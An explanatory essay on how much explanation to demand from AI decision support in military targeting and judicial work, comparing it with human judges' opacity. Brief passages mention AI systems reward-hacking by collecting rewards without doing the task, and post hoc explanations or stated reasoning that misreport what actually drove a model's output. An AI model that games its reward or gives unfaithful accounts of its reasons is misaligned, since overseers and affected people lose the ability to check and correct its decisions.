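# Explainability requirements for AI decision support in military targeting and legal judgement

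## What AI decision support is and what counts as an explanation

An AI decision-support system is software that uses artificial intelligence to propose, rank or assess options for a person who formally makes the decision. Armed forces use such software to find and rank targets. Judges and their staff use it to research law, summarise documents and, in some courts, estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Explainability requirements are legal or policy demands that somebody be able to say why the software produced a given output. How far they should go is disputed, partly because the people who receive the output cannot fully explain their own judgements either.

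AI decision support is now common in both military targeting and judicial work. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the US military's main targeting platform went from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September. The Pentagon's chief AI officer credited it with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran. In December 2025, a Northwestern University team surveyed a random sample of 502 US federal judges. Only 112 replied, and judges interested in AI may have been more likely to do so. Of those who replied, more than 60 percent had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, according to *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (Northwestern Engineering, 2026).

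Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, divide the work of AI decision support systems into describing (filtering and flagging information), predicting (forecasting where enemy troops will move, for example) and recommending (nominating a target or a course of action). One system may do all three. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks targets without human intervention once activated. The difference can depend on a setting, as with the Patriot air-defence missile system, which leaves the decision to engage to its operator in manual mode but engages by itself in "auto-fire" mode. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, use the word "support" only with a warning, because it presumes that the software strengthens the human role, while in many cases the software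 seems to shrink that role.

### Planning a strike

The best-documented military example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the Pentagon. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the system's role from the collection of sensor data to the strike.

The software first looks for possible targets. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models, which recognise objects in images, search live satellite and drone feeds and put a yellow box around anything that looks like a target. Human analysts then confirm or reject the label.

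Identifying a person takes more inference than identifying a vehicle. Software can compare someone's movements, calls and contacts with those of known suspects and flag the person if they are similar. Nadibaidze and colleagues describe an early case, the US National Security Agency's Skynet programme, which reportedly used machine-learning algorithms to analyse phone records from Pakistan and give each person a score, with high scores marking suspected couriers of terrorist groups. The scores informed drone strikes, although they were probably one input among several.

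Decision support can also set priorities. *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*, published by The Decoder, relays Washington Post reporting that Maven suggested hundreds of targets in that war, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Defense One (2026) pointed out that Claude, Anthropic's language model, was only one component of Maven. Even when a person must check each target, the ranking affects which ones they check first and which they never get to.

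The next step is a collateral damage estimate, a structured forecast of the civilian harm a planned strike would cause. A military may pair it with a casualty cut-off value, the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs approval from a higher authority. Blanchard and Bruun say only that commentators have suggested using AI here, for instance to map critical infrastructure near a target, and Nadibaidze and colleagues list assessing civilian damage among AI's potential uses. In *Designing Lawful Military AI*, Assaad and Dorsey (2025) doubt that engineers can build safeguards for this kind of assessment into the software at all.

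Tools for recommending weapons are more developed. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a Maven user selects a target that the AI has detected, and an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other assets that could hit it. The user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the strike from the same screen and watches the effects through the same feeds. This saves a lot of labour. CSIS cites an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which a targeting cell of roughly 20 people performed as well as an Iraq war cell that had drawn on more than 2,000.

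### Court work

A risk score is a number, or a band such as "high", that a statistical model computes from facts like a defendant's age and past convictions. It estimates the chance that the defendant will miss a hearing or commit another offence, and judges in many US courts see one when they decide on bail or a sentence. The logic resembles Skynet's in that the score is based on how people with similar records behaved. Some scores come from short points tables that anyone can add up by hand, while others come from a vendor's proprietary model.

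Research and drafting tools are newer. In the Northwestern survey, 30 percent of judges used AI for legal research and 15.5 percent for reviewing documents. Only 1.8 percent used it to draft orders, opinions or other documents for filing, and 2.7 percent to edit them, according to Practice Source's *Lawsites Report*. Use is growing for tasks between research and drafting. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) described judges trying AI for jury instructions, procedural histories and questions to ask at hearings, and one magistrate judge who used it during a hearing to look up a point that had just come up.

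Judges in England and Wales receive more cautious advice. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) accepts the use of AI for summarising and administrative work but recommends against it for legal research and analysis. Research is the most common use among the American judges, but they mostly use specialist legal products, whereas the English warnings mainly concern public chatbots. In October 2026 the English judiciary added a position statement that, according to Scottish Legal News' *England*, bars AI from determining the outcome of a case or displacing a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion.

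### The standards that people apply

The law of armed conflict, also known as international humanitarian law, sets three basic rules for choosing and attacking targets. One of these, distinction, permits attackers to direct attacks only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. A school is therefore a lawful target only if its use has turned it into a military objective.

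The rule of proportionality in attack prohibits an attack if the attacker should expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule permits some civilian deaths but doesn't specify how many a given military advantage would justify.

Precautions in attack are the duties to verify targets and take all feasible steps to spare civilians, including when choosing weapons. They apply before and during an attack.

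A judge has a different kind of duty, which is to give reasons. In most legal systems a judge who decides a contested case must set out the findings and the legal grounds for the result, so that the losing side can see why it lost and a higher court can check the decision. Scott Sullivan, a professor at the US Military Academy, adds in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024) that written opinions legitimise and shape legal rules.

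In both fields, the law requires a person to apply an open-ended term, such as "excessive" or "reasonable", and holds that person responsible for the result. Sullivan cites a US naval handbook whose drafters found no definition of direct participation in hostilities in international law and left combatants to make an honest determination from the facts they have. Using software does not transfer that responsibility. Assaad and Dorsey insist that commanders remain answerable for verifying targets and weighing harm whatever technology they use, and English judges are personally responsible for anything issued in their name.

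The two fields differ in who receives the reasons. A judge usually gives them to the parties, often in public, while a commander's reasons may be kept in a classified file. A judge's duty to give reasons covers the judgment itself, and judges in England and Wales have no general obligation to describe the research or preparation behind it. An English judge who has used a chatbot to summarise the papers must therefore still give reasons for the decision, but ordinarily need not tell the parties about the chatbot.

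### Three sources of opacity

A decision process is opaque when the people who need to understand its actual grounds cannot. Sullivan borrows a classification from computer science that divides opacity into three kinds by source, and expects military AI to have all three.

The first is secrecy. Governments classify the details of targeting software, and vendors of court software may claim that theirs are trade secrets. The second is lack of expertise, since an outsider who has all the documents may still not understand them. In principle, both have remedies. A court can order disclosure, a government can grant a security clearance, and a defendant can hire an expert.

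The third is a mismatch between the model's workings and human understanding. A neural network, the type of model behind most recent advances in AI, turns inputs into outputs through millions or billions of numerical settings adjusted during training. An engineer can print out every setting and still be unable to explain, in terms a person could use, why the network classified a truck as a missile launcher. Sullivan quotes a scholar who thinks no amount of mathematical knowledge would help. Researchers who study the inner workings of these networks would dispute that, but nobody can yet give a commander a complete account of a large model's reasoning.

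Human minds also fit the definition. A judge cannot list everything that made one witness seem more credible than another, and a brain scan would not reveal the missing reasons. Much of the disagreement about AI is over whether it is fair to compare AI with human minds in this way.

### What people mean by an explanation

If a model labels a truck in a drone video as a mobile missile launcher and a commander asks why, several different things could count as an answer.

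One way to explain an output is to use an interpretable model from the start, meaning one simple enough for a person to follow from inputs to output. Such a model might add points for the truck's length, its number of axles and a tube on its back. The analyst can redo the sum and see which feature made the difference. But something has to measure those features first, and if a neural network does so, the analyst can't follow that step.

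Another is a post hoc explanation, in which a second method or the model itself accounts for the output afterwards. A second program might shade the parts of the image that most affected the label, or a language model might write a paragraph of reasons. The important property is faithfulness, which is how closely the explanation matches what produced the output. An unfaithful explanation could point to the tube when the network had responded to the desert track under the wheels, and it would look just as convincing to an analyst.

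A design explanation describes how the way a system was built produced its behaviour. Here, the explanation might be that nearly all the launchers in the training images stood on desert tracks. Such an explanation accounts for a pattern of mistakes better than it accounts for a single label.

Traceability is the ability to follow an output back to its data, the age and source of that data, and the people who approved each step. The commander would learn which drone took the video, how long ago, and which analyst confirmed the label. These details do not explain why the network chose "launcher", but they can prevent a mistaken strike. If the video is out of date, a missile can hit the wrong place even when the model works as designed.

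The commander may also want a justification, meaning a case for the decision itself. A justification consists of practical reasons, which are the considerations a person cites in support of an act, rather than the mental processes that caused it. An example is "The launcher was about to fire and the road was empty."

Philosophers also distinguish between motivating reasons, which led the decision-maker to the decision, and normative reasons, which would make the decision right. The two can differ, as when a judge refuses bail out of irritation with the defendant and then writes a sound paragraph about the risk of flight. The judge has given good normative reasons but concealed the motivating one.

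Policy documents do not use these meanings consistently. Sullivan notes that NATO's first AI strategy listed explainability and traceability as one principle, while the US-led political declaration of 2023 on military AI requires transparent and auditable data sources, design procedures and documentation but omits explainability. Readers who equate traceability with explanation will miss this omission.

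### Who needs an explanation, and when

| Who | When | What they need to find out | What helps most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator: an intelligence analyst, a judge's clerk | While the output is on the screen | Whether this output is wrong | The source data and their age; an interpretable model or a faithful explanation |
| Decision-maker: a commander, a judge | Before deciding | How much weight the output can bear | Traceability, known error rates, material for a justification |
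| Reviewer: a weapons lawyer, an investigator, an appeal court | Before the system enters service, and again after a decision | Whether the system is fit for its use; whether the decision was lawful | A design explanation, the full record, the decision-maker's reasons |
| Affected person: a defendant, a litigant, a survivor of a strike | At a hearing, or after the harm | Why this happened, and how to contest it | A justification in plain language; access to the data about them |

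The operator's main danger is overreliance, which means following an AI recommendation when it is wrong. Time pressure increases this danger. Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days is about 340 a day, or one every four minutes around the clock. Many teams work in parallel, so this rate does not measure how long anyone spent on a single target, but an explanation that takes an hour to read is no use to most operators, although an investigator may have months to study it.

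A system may also change after reviewers have approved it. Maven began as a tool for analysing video, and Assaad and Dorsey recount how its operators experimented with it until it became a tool for targeting. A legal review of the first version would no longer have been relevant.

### Four views

There are four main views on how much explanation to demand from AI. Supporters of the equal-standard view would hold AI to the same standard of explanation as people, while supporters of the higher-standard view would demand better explanations from AI. Supporters of the justification view argue that proven reliability and a sound case for the decision can replace an account of how the AI reached it. Supporters of the human-judgement view argue that people must do some of the weighing of values themselves, however well the AI explains itself.

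## The case for holding AI to the same standard as people

A judge who refuses bail might write that the defendant has missed two hearings and has relatives abroad. Nobody then asks the judge to explain what happened in their brain, and the judge couldn't do so. Supporters of holding AI to the same standard would accept the same kind of explanation when software helps make the decision.

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argued in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that policy documents of the time commonly held AI to a standard of explanation that the people now making the same decisions don't meet either. In 2018, for example, a UK House of Lords committee opposed deploying any AI that could substantially affect someone's life unless it could generate "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. The committee also wanted regulators to be able to insist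 on more transparent AI in law, medicine and finance, even if that made it less accurate.

### The argument in steps

Their argument runs roughly as follows.

1. People who must explain an official decision give practical reasons. They do not reveal the mental processes that caused the decision, and often they could not.
2. Practical reasons are generally good enough. They tell the losing side what to contest and give a reviewer something to check.
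3. Engineers can extract reasons of a similar kind from AI systems, such as a list of the factors that counted and how heavily.
4. How much explanation to demand should depend on what is at stake, and not on whether a person or a machine decides.
5. To require the inner workings of an AI system while accepting practical reasons from people is therefore a double standard. If the most accurate systems are also the hardest to inspect, it may keep better tools out of the places that most need them.

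Much of the support for the claim that human decisions are also opaque comes from the courts. Appeal courts seldom overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was credible, and they review discretionary decisions only within narrow limits. A sentencing judge may state how much weight each factor received, but how the judge chose those weights remains hidden. Zerilli and colleagues add that a judge who has already settled on a fair outcome may search the precedents until they find support for it.

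Zerilli and colleagues borrow four styles of explanation that software could offer from earlier research, and illustrate them with car insurance. An insurer could list what raised or lowered a driver's predicted risk, report what share of similar drivers got the cheapest rate, describe a comparable past customer, or name the change that would have altered the result, such as doing no more than 10 percent of one's driving at night. The first and last come closest to what a judge writes. Zerilli and colleagues accept that all four, which are post hoc explanations, simplify, but they think a judge's reasons also simplify a much messier process.

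One objection to an equal standard is that a single algorithm can rule on millions of people, while a judge handles one case at a time. Zerilli and colleagues answer that a supreme court's ruling binds a whole country, and that a wide effect just means high stakes, which call for more scrutiny of people and machines alike. An equal standard can still be strict, since they want certification and regular independent review of results for high-stakes decisions.

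Another objection is that nobody can punish an algorithm. Supporters of a shared standard reply that punishment exists to counter bad incentives, which machines do not have. This reply is less convincing for systems trained by trial and reward, because they can learn to collect the reward without doing the task.

Part of their case is the assumption that software has less deep-seated bias than people do. They exclude tools designed to harm groups of people from this assumption, and give lethal autonomous weapons as the example. Software that ranks targets for a human commander is not an autonomous weapon, but it is much closer to the excluded tools than an insurance model is.

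### Dennett's three stances

The argument depends on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between three "stances" people can take to explain or predict how something behaves. From the physical stance, they explain it by physics and chemistry. From the design stance, they explain it by how its parts work together to do a job. Dennett's example was a child who can work a video recorder because they know what each button is designed to do, even though they know nothing about the electronics. From the intentional stance, people treat the thing as having beliefs and desires, and expect it to do whatever would make sense given both.

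The bail decision can be explained in three ways. A physical explanation would describe the chemistry of the judge's neurons. A design explanation would describe how memory, attention and emotion combine to produce judgements of risk, but psychologists understand only parts of that process. A defence lawyer can use only the intentional explanation, which is that the judge believed the defendant would flee and wanted the trial to go ahead.

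Zerilli and colleagues think that people who ask to see inside an AI system are asking for a design explanation, which no legal system has required of a judge. They would explain the decisions of both judges and AI systems at the intentional level, in terms of beliefs and desires. They treat such terms as a useful summary of complicated machinery, in people as well as in computers, so they aren't committed to the view that a risk-scoring model has beliefs.

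But a summary can be wrong. The intentional explanation "The model took the truck for a launcher because of the tube" is unfaithful if the desert track produced the label. An analyst would have to run tests or look inside the model to find out. Dennett's scheme helps settle what form an explanation should take, but readers still need some way to check the explanation. They also need a way to check a judge's reasons, which is why experiments on people matter here.

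### Buckner's version and the legal version

In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, Buckner (2021) draws on the study of animal minds to describe "anthropofabulation", the mistake of scoring nonhuman performance against an inflated picture of human competence. It is the opposite of the mistake that researchers in that field have long guarded against, reading human qualities into animals. Critics commit anthropofabulation when they fault neural networks for being black boxes without asking how transparent people are. They also complain that networks "reward-hack", or exploit the scoring instead of learning the task, and Buckner responds that people are notorious for this too.

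Buckner's argument is about whether neural networks resemble human minds, not about regulation. If he is right, people tend to overestimate how transparent humans are. That doesn't mean a court should accept the same explanation from a person and an AI system, because two equally opaque decision-makers could still need different safeguards.

*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) makes the legal version of the argument, which does address regulation. It recommends holding AI, for now, to a standard of explanation similar to the one US law applies to people. The paper came from a group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists convened by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. The group worried that without such a standard, legally accountable people could use software to avoid responsibility, and that stricter demands would burden developers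 for little benefit.

"Accountability of AI Under the Law: The Role of Explanation" found that people generally owe an explanation when a decision affects somebody else, when knowing about an error would be useful, and when there is reason to suspect one. Beyond that, the law varies widely. A judge must explain a criminal sentence but can rule on a request for a hearing with little or no explanation, and nobody can compel a jury to say why it believed a witness. "The same standard as people" is therefore many standards, and anyone applying it to a new AI tool has to decide which human decision the tool's output most resembles.

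Doshi-Velez and colleagues found more agreement on what a legal explanation should contain. It should answer at least one of these questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the outcome, and why two similar cases came out differently. None of these requires examining the system's internals. To find out whether race affected a loan decision, an investigator can resubmit the application with only the race changed and see whether the decision changes. They call the underlying requirement counterfactual faithfulness, meaning that a stated reason has to predict what would happen if the facts were different.

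This requirement is stricter than the one Zerilli and colleagues defend. A practical reason can justify a decision without having caused it, as with the irritated judge, whereas a counterfactually faithful reason must have made a difference to the decision. If the law requires counterfactually faithful reasons, it's fair to ask how often people provide them.

### What people know about their own reasons

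*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), the classic review, describes experiments in which people misidentified the causes of their own behaviour. In the best-known one, shoppers examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and picked the pair they thought was best. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice when asked directly.

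Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked to explain a choice often rely on a plausible theory of why anyone would make it, rather than observing their own reasons. The theory is sometimes correct, but an onlooker could have guessed the same reason just as well.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found an effect now known as choice blindness. They showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants caught no more than about a quarter of the swaps. In the other cases they explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by pointing to features that only the rejected face had.

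Doshi-Velez and colleagues overstate the evidence a little when they cite Nisbett and Wilson for the statement that people are "notoriously inaccurate" when they explain themselves afterwards. The shoppers had no good reason to prefer one of four identical pairs of stockings, so any reason they gave was bound to be wrong. The face experiment shows that people can invent reasons for a choice they never made, but not that they invented their reasons for the choices they did make. Both choices were also trivial, whereas a judge has a file, two sets of arguments and time to think, and expects somebody to check the result.

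Judges may also differ from shoppers. Holste and Spamann (2025), in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*, report that lay people behave very differently from judges in most experiments on specifically legal tasks. They argue that only fairly realistic experiments with real judges are likely to produce findings that apply in court.

### An experiment with federal judges

In an experiment reported in *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal based on a real case from the international war-crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The defendant was a general who had sent ammunition, fuel and officers to an allied armed group, knowing that it was committing atrocities. Both sides agreed that this aid was not "specifically directed" at the crimes. The judges had to decide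 whether the law required specific direction, in which case the general would go free.

Spamann and Klöhn randomly varied the defendant and the precedent that judges read about. Some judges read about a Serb general who had told the trial court he regretted only that so many of Serbia's enemies had survived. Others read about a Croat general who had expressed deep regret at the bloodshed and later joined a reconciliation commission. These differences had no bearing on the legal question. Each judge also received one of two earlier decisions by the same tribunal, which conflicted on "specific direction", though neither was strictly binding.

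Law professors surveyed for the study predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. The precedent had no detectable effect, but 13 of 15 judges upheld the Serb's conviction while 7 of 17 upheld the Croat's, a difference of 45 percentage points. The study's *Online Appendix* (2026) lists every vote.

The appendix also prints the judges' written reasons. According to Spamann and Klöhn, these do not mention the defendants' characteristics and focus on precedent, the statute and policy. One judge came close to an exception, upholding the Croat's conviction "whatever remorse he expresses after it was over". The reasons otherwise read like ordinary legal analysis, and the oddity appears only when they are compared. One of the precedents had flatly rejected the "specific direction" requirement. All five judges who mentioned that precedent in the Serb's case followed it, but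 three of the six who mentioned it in the Croat's case did not.

The sample is small, and the data are somewhat messy. Three judges seem to have entered the wrong vote, since their reasons support the opposite result. Correcting those votes gives 14 of 15 against 9 of 17, a gap of 40 percentage points. Also excluding three other judges who gave no reasons reduces the gap to about 33 points. It is still large, but a few judges voting differently could have changed it substantially.

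Later experiments found weaker evidence that sympathy affects judges' decisions. Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues (2020), in *Are there Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging*, extended the experiment to 299 judges in seven countries, and the gap between the two defendants fell to nine points, which is borderline significant (p = .06). The 299 include the American judges, so the gap among the others was presumably smaller. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges a car-accident case and found no evidence that sympathy affected their decisions.

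So the claim that sympathy drives judges is weakly supported, but the finding about precedent has held up better. For judges outside the United States, Spamann and colleagues added the strongest precedent they could devise, a disguised version of the tribunal's actual ruling on the same facts. Among judges who discussed precedent in their reasons, those who had this ruling upheld the conviction only 11 percentage points less often than those whose precedent favoured conviction, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Klerman and Spamann likewise found at best weak evidence that the law affected the result. Judges wrote as though the legal sources had decided the case, but changing those sources made little difference to the outcome.

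These findings don't make written reasons worthless. The experiments concern open legal questions, whereas Spamann and colleagues point out that every US court has respected the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling on same-sex marriage, including courts that had previously decided the other way. An experiment on a group also can't identify which judges gave inaccurate reasons. Even taken at face value, the original 45-point gap implies that many of the judges would have voted the same way whichever defendant they had, so their reasons might be entirely accurate.

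In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI language model, the same war-crimes appeal that the American judges had decided. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and sympathy did not, while the reverse was true of the judges. In this one case, the model's rulings followed the legal sources more closely than the judges' rulings did.

An AI system that follows the law and ignores sympathy is not necessarily a better judge. Spamann and Klöhn (2024) gave the case to 91 law students in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, and the students also followed the law and ignored sympathy. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that Posner asked in a 2026 lecture whether anyone would want law students as judges. He also doubted that the reasons an AI system gives actually drive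 its decisions, so both human judges and AI systems may give public reasons that differ from their real ones.

### Why judges seem easier to understand

Few people object to how opaque human decisions are, perhaps because, as Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022) suggest in *The Human Black-Box*, people overestimate how well they understand them. In three experiments, each with about 400 online participants, participants considered a decision made by either a professional or an algorithm and rated how well they understood the process, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). Half of them first had to explain the process in detail, a standard way of exposing false confidence.

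| Decision | Professional, rated straight away | Algorithm, rated straight away | Professional, rated after explaining | Algorithm, rated after explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging a defendant's risk of reoffending | 5.35 | 3.96 | 3.22 | 3.03 |
| Assessing job applicants from video interviews | 5.92 | 4.15 | 3.74 | 2.94 |
| Diagnosing disease from MRI scans | 4.69 | 3.17 | 2.94 | 2.61 |

People who rated their understanding straight away thought they understood the judge much better than the algorithm. Among those who first had to explain the process, this gap almost disappeared, because explaining lowered the rating for the judge by more than two points and the rating for the algorithm by less than one. For the recruiter, a gap of 0.8 points remained after people explained the process.

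Bonezzi and colleagues think the false confidence comes partly from projection, in which people imagine how they would make the decision and assume that the judge does much the same. In a further experiment, they told some participants that ordinary people find it easy to assess a defendant's risk and told others that people find it very difficult. After having to explain how the judge decides, the "easy" group lost 1.38 points of confidence in their understanding, while the "difficult" group, which had claimed less understanding to begin with, lost only 0.48. The manipulation made no significant difference to how well people thought they understood the algorithm.

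This helps to explain why the public might tolerate opacity in a judge but object to it in software. It does not establish that the two are equally opaque. The ratings measure what online participants thought they knew, and someone who cannot describe how a radiologist reads a scan may know little about radiology, while a radiologist might describe it much better. The House of Lords committee might also have had better grounds for its demand than a false sense of understanding judges.

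### From opaque people to an equal standard

The experiments support a modest version of the claim about people: their stated reasons are sometimes wrong, they often can't tell, and training as a judge does not prevent this. The experiments alone do not show that AI should be held to the same standard as people, and Günther and Kasirzadeh, among others, reject that inference. Someone could accept all the evidence and conclude instead that human decisions need closer checking.

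The step is even harder in military targeting because none of these experiments involved commanders. The people harmed by a strike also can't appeal it beforehand, whereas in court much of the value of practical reasons is that the losing side can use them to appeal.

Zerilli and colleagues granted that if AI became far more accurate and less discriminatory than people, regulators could probably justify holding it to a higher standard. They saw no similar case for stricter explanation requirements, because to their knowledge nobody had argued that AI has more potential for transparency than people have. Doshi-Velez and colleagues had come close to arguing this two years earlier. They noted that developers can build an AI system to store its inputs and intermediate steps exactly, and that the system is under no social pressure to give a respectable answer. But they also noted that developers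 have to plan for explanation in advance. If nobody recorded a defendant's age, no one can work out later whether age affected the score, whereas a doctor facing a lawsuit can at least try to answer a new question.

If developers have kept the records, an auditor can rerun a bail file through the same version of the software, changing only the defendant's nationality, and see whether the score changes. Spamann and Klöhn needed 32 judges for a comparable test, and still could not say whether any particular judge would have ruled differently if the defendant's nationality had been different.

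## The case for a higher standard for AI

The philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh would hold AI to a higher standard of transparency than people, partly because software is often easier to inspect. They start from a principle that Zerilli and colleagues also accept: consequential decisions should be as transparent as is reasonably practical. If engineers can make software more transparent than a person, that principle already sets a higher standard for software.

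### Faults that only the design reveals

Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX 8, crashed in 2018, killing 189 people. Software that adjusted the aircraft's angle relied on a single sensor. When the sensor malfunctioned, the software pushed the nose down.

Dennett's intentional stance accurately describes the software as "believing" that the aircraft was climbing and "deciding" to correct this, but that description doesn't help anyone prevent the next crash. One bad sensor could produce the false belief, and only an explanation of the software's design would identify this fault.

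Günther and Kasirzadeh find that the same is sometimes true of people. When a neurological disorder makes someone swear involuntarily, for example, we explain the swearing by the disorder rather than by a wish to insult anyone. But neuroscientists can seldom give a design explanation of what a person does, whereas engineers often can for software. Engineers can also change the software, so they are answerable for its behaviour in a way that nobody is for another adult's brain.

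A supporter of the equal-standard view could reply that this point concerns accident investigation. A defendant has no use for an explanation of a system's design, and Zerilli and colleagues already wanted certification and regular review for high-stakes systems. The supporter would be right about who needs a design explanation, but would concede much of the case for a higher standard, because nobody who reviews a judge's work receives one.

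The aircraft example is also easier than the cases in dispute, because its software followed rules that engineers had written and could read, while a neural network's errors seldom trace back to one bad choice. Günther and Kasirzadeh treat the higher standard as a default that could be set aside if it kept a powerful but opaque model from producing a breakthrough.

### Models without reasons to state

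The equal-standard view assumes that engineers can extract something like reasons from an AI system. Günther and Kasirzadeh doubt this for what they call proper black boxes. They imagine a network that takes in 1,200 numbers, each standing for the colour of one pixel, and decides whether a photograph contains a dog. Inside the network, the pixels combine into further quantities, and one that matters a lot might be

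x₁⁷ · (1/x₂³) · x₄ · ∛x₅

Some of these quantities correspond to an edge or a patch of colour, but many correspond to nothing people have a word for. A list of the factors that influenced a decision would therefore contain entries that nobody could understand.

Asking what would have changed the answer doesn't help much either. The network might have labelled the photograph a dog if the second pixel had been blue, but that pixel may make no difference in the next photograph. Dennett allowed talk of a system's beliefs only where it helps people predict what the system will do, and talking about this network's beliefs doesn't help them do that.

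The obvious reply is that an approximate reason is enough. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters, 2022) reports that Zerilli has since proposed a similar test, in which an explanation should let people predict a system's outputs much better than chance, and at least as well as human explanations let them predict human decisions. "Long vehicle with a tube on its back" might pass this test even if the network computes something slightly different.

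Günther and Kasirzadeh object that nobody can verify an approximation without access to what it approximates. That is a little too strong, because an engineer can test the explanation's predictions on new images. The test can't rule out failures on kinds of image that nobody thought to try, and many of those will come up in a war.

The proposed fallback, a design explanation, is a poor substitute in court because it tells a defendant how engineers trained the model, not why the defendant's score was high. If there really are no reasons to give for a model's score, that seems a better argument for not using the model on defendants than for explaining it more thoroughly.

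### Reasons as commitments

Peters thinks the comparison between human and AI explanations overlooks what people do after they give a reason. If a recruiter rejects an applicant for lack of experience and soon afterwards hires somebody with none, colleagues will complain. Most recruiters know this, so they have a motive to stick to the reasons they give. Philosophers call this effect mindshaping. Even if a stated reason wasn't the real reason for the original decision, it may become the real reason for later ones.

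In follow-ups to the choice-blindness experiments, participants who had received the wrong photograph later chose again between the same two faces. They kept picking the face they had defended instead of the one they had originally preferred. In another study that Peters describes, Strandberg and colleagues misled people about how they had rated a political statement. Many accepted the false rating as their own and argued for it. The change in attitude lasted at least a week, especially among those who had given reasons.

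Post hoc explanation methods do not change the model they explain. LIME, a prominent one, makes small changes to an input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple weighted sum that imitates the model near that case. Peters imagines a model that relies on ethnicity to predict reoffending, while its explainer reports age because the two are correlated in the records. The explanation will stay wrong until a programmer notices. A judge who had cited age, by contrast, would be under some pressure to decide the next case by age.

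It is hard to tell how strong this pressure is. The follow-up experiments show that people stand by a choice, but not that they apply the reason they gave to a new case. People seldom accuse each other of inconsistency, and Peters also infers from this that stated reasons are fairly reliable. But the American judges in Spamann and Klöhn's experiment also looked consistent until someone compared their opinions. Peters knows of no study that compares how well human and AI explanations predict later decisions, and claims only that people are sometimes more transparent than AI.

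The argument also assumes that one program decides and another explains, which is not how a language model works when it reasons in text before answering. The model writes its reasoning a piece at a time, and everything it has written becomes input for what comes next, so the reasoning can influence the answer, though it does not always determine it. This is the feedback Peters found missing in 2022.

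Commitment from one case to the next depends on access to earlier rulings. A judge and the lawyers remember last month's ruling, but a language model that starts each case afresh has no access to it unless the court's software supplies earlier rulings or the model's developers train it on them. Both are possible, so this difference between people and AI now depends on how a system is built. A published points table doesn't have this problem because its results always follow from its stated reasons.

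Peters also argues that an experienced judge's hunch may have begun as a rule that the judge learned consciously and applied until it became automatic. The hunch would then rest on good reasoning, even if the judge has forgotten it, whereas a network's equivalent comes from correlations in data. Peters admits that people absorb prejudices in the same way.

### The institutions around a judge

The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure objects to comparing a single brain with a single neural network. Judges work among opposing lawyers, professional norms and appeal courts, which catch some of an individual's mistakes. Maclure calls ignoring this setting an "atomistic bias", and wants the law to require organisations that automate decisions to show that they can explain and justify them to the people affected. He bases this duty on John Rawls's idea of public reason, roughly that those who exercise public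 power must justify it on grounds that citizens can share.

Legal advice works similarly, as *Metarules, Judgment and the Algorithmic Future of Financial Regulation in the UK* points out. Clients often follow a solicitor's recommendation without hearing every factor behind it, but the solicitor is bound by professional rules and must be ready to justify the advice if asked. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* adds that outsiders can often explain a human decision from social norms they already know, even when the person who made it can't.

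Institutions can oversee software too. Da Silva, replying to Maclure about medicine, argues that public agencies can check an unexplainable system's accuracy and safety well enough to satisfy public reason. Maclure's view is close to this, and considers institutional remedies more trustworthy than technical ones in many cases. They disagree about how much an institution has to know about a system to correct it.

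*Supervising Automated Decisions* (2023) argues that the person deciding has to know the reasons for a prediction to give it its proper weight. One example is COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment product used in US courts. Its questionnaire asks defendants, among other things, how hard it is for them to find a job above the minimum wage, but the court sees only the score. A judge who hears that the defendant is out of work can't tell how far the score already reflects this, and may count it twice. The obstacle in this case is a trade secret, so disclosure might be enough to remove it.

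Maclure's argument is weaker where the institutions that check human decisions are weaker. For example, appeal courts mostly defer to trial judges on the credibility of witnesses, and nobody in a targeting cell represents the people a strike could hit.

### Mistakes that people would not make

Hill argues in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* that even if AI is as transparent as people are, it may not be transparent enough. We accept opacity in one another because we know roughly what lies behind it. Human minds evolved slowly and resemble each other, and we have watched them for a long time, while AI systems change quickly and differ in their data and goals.

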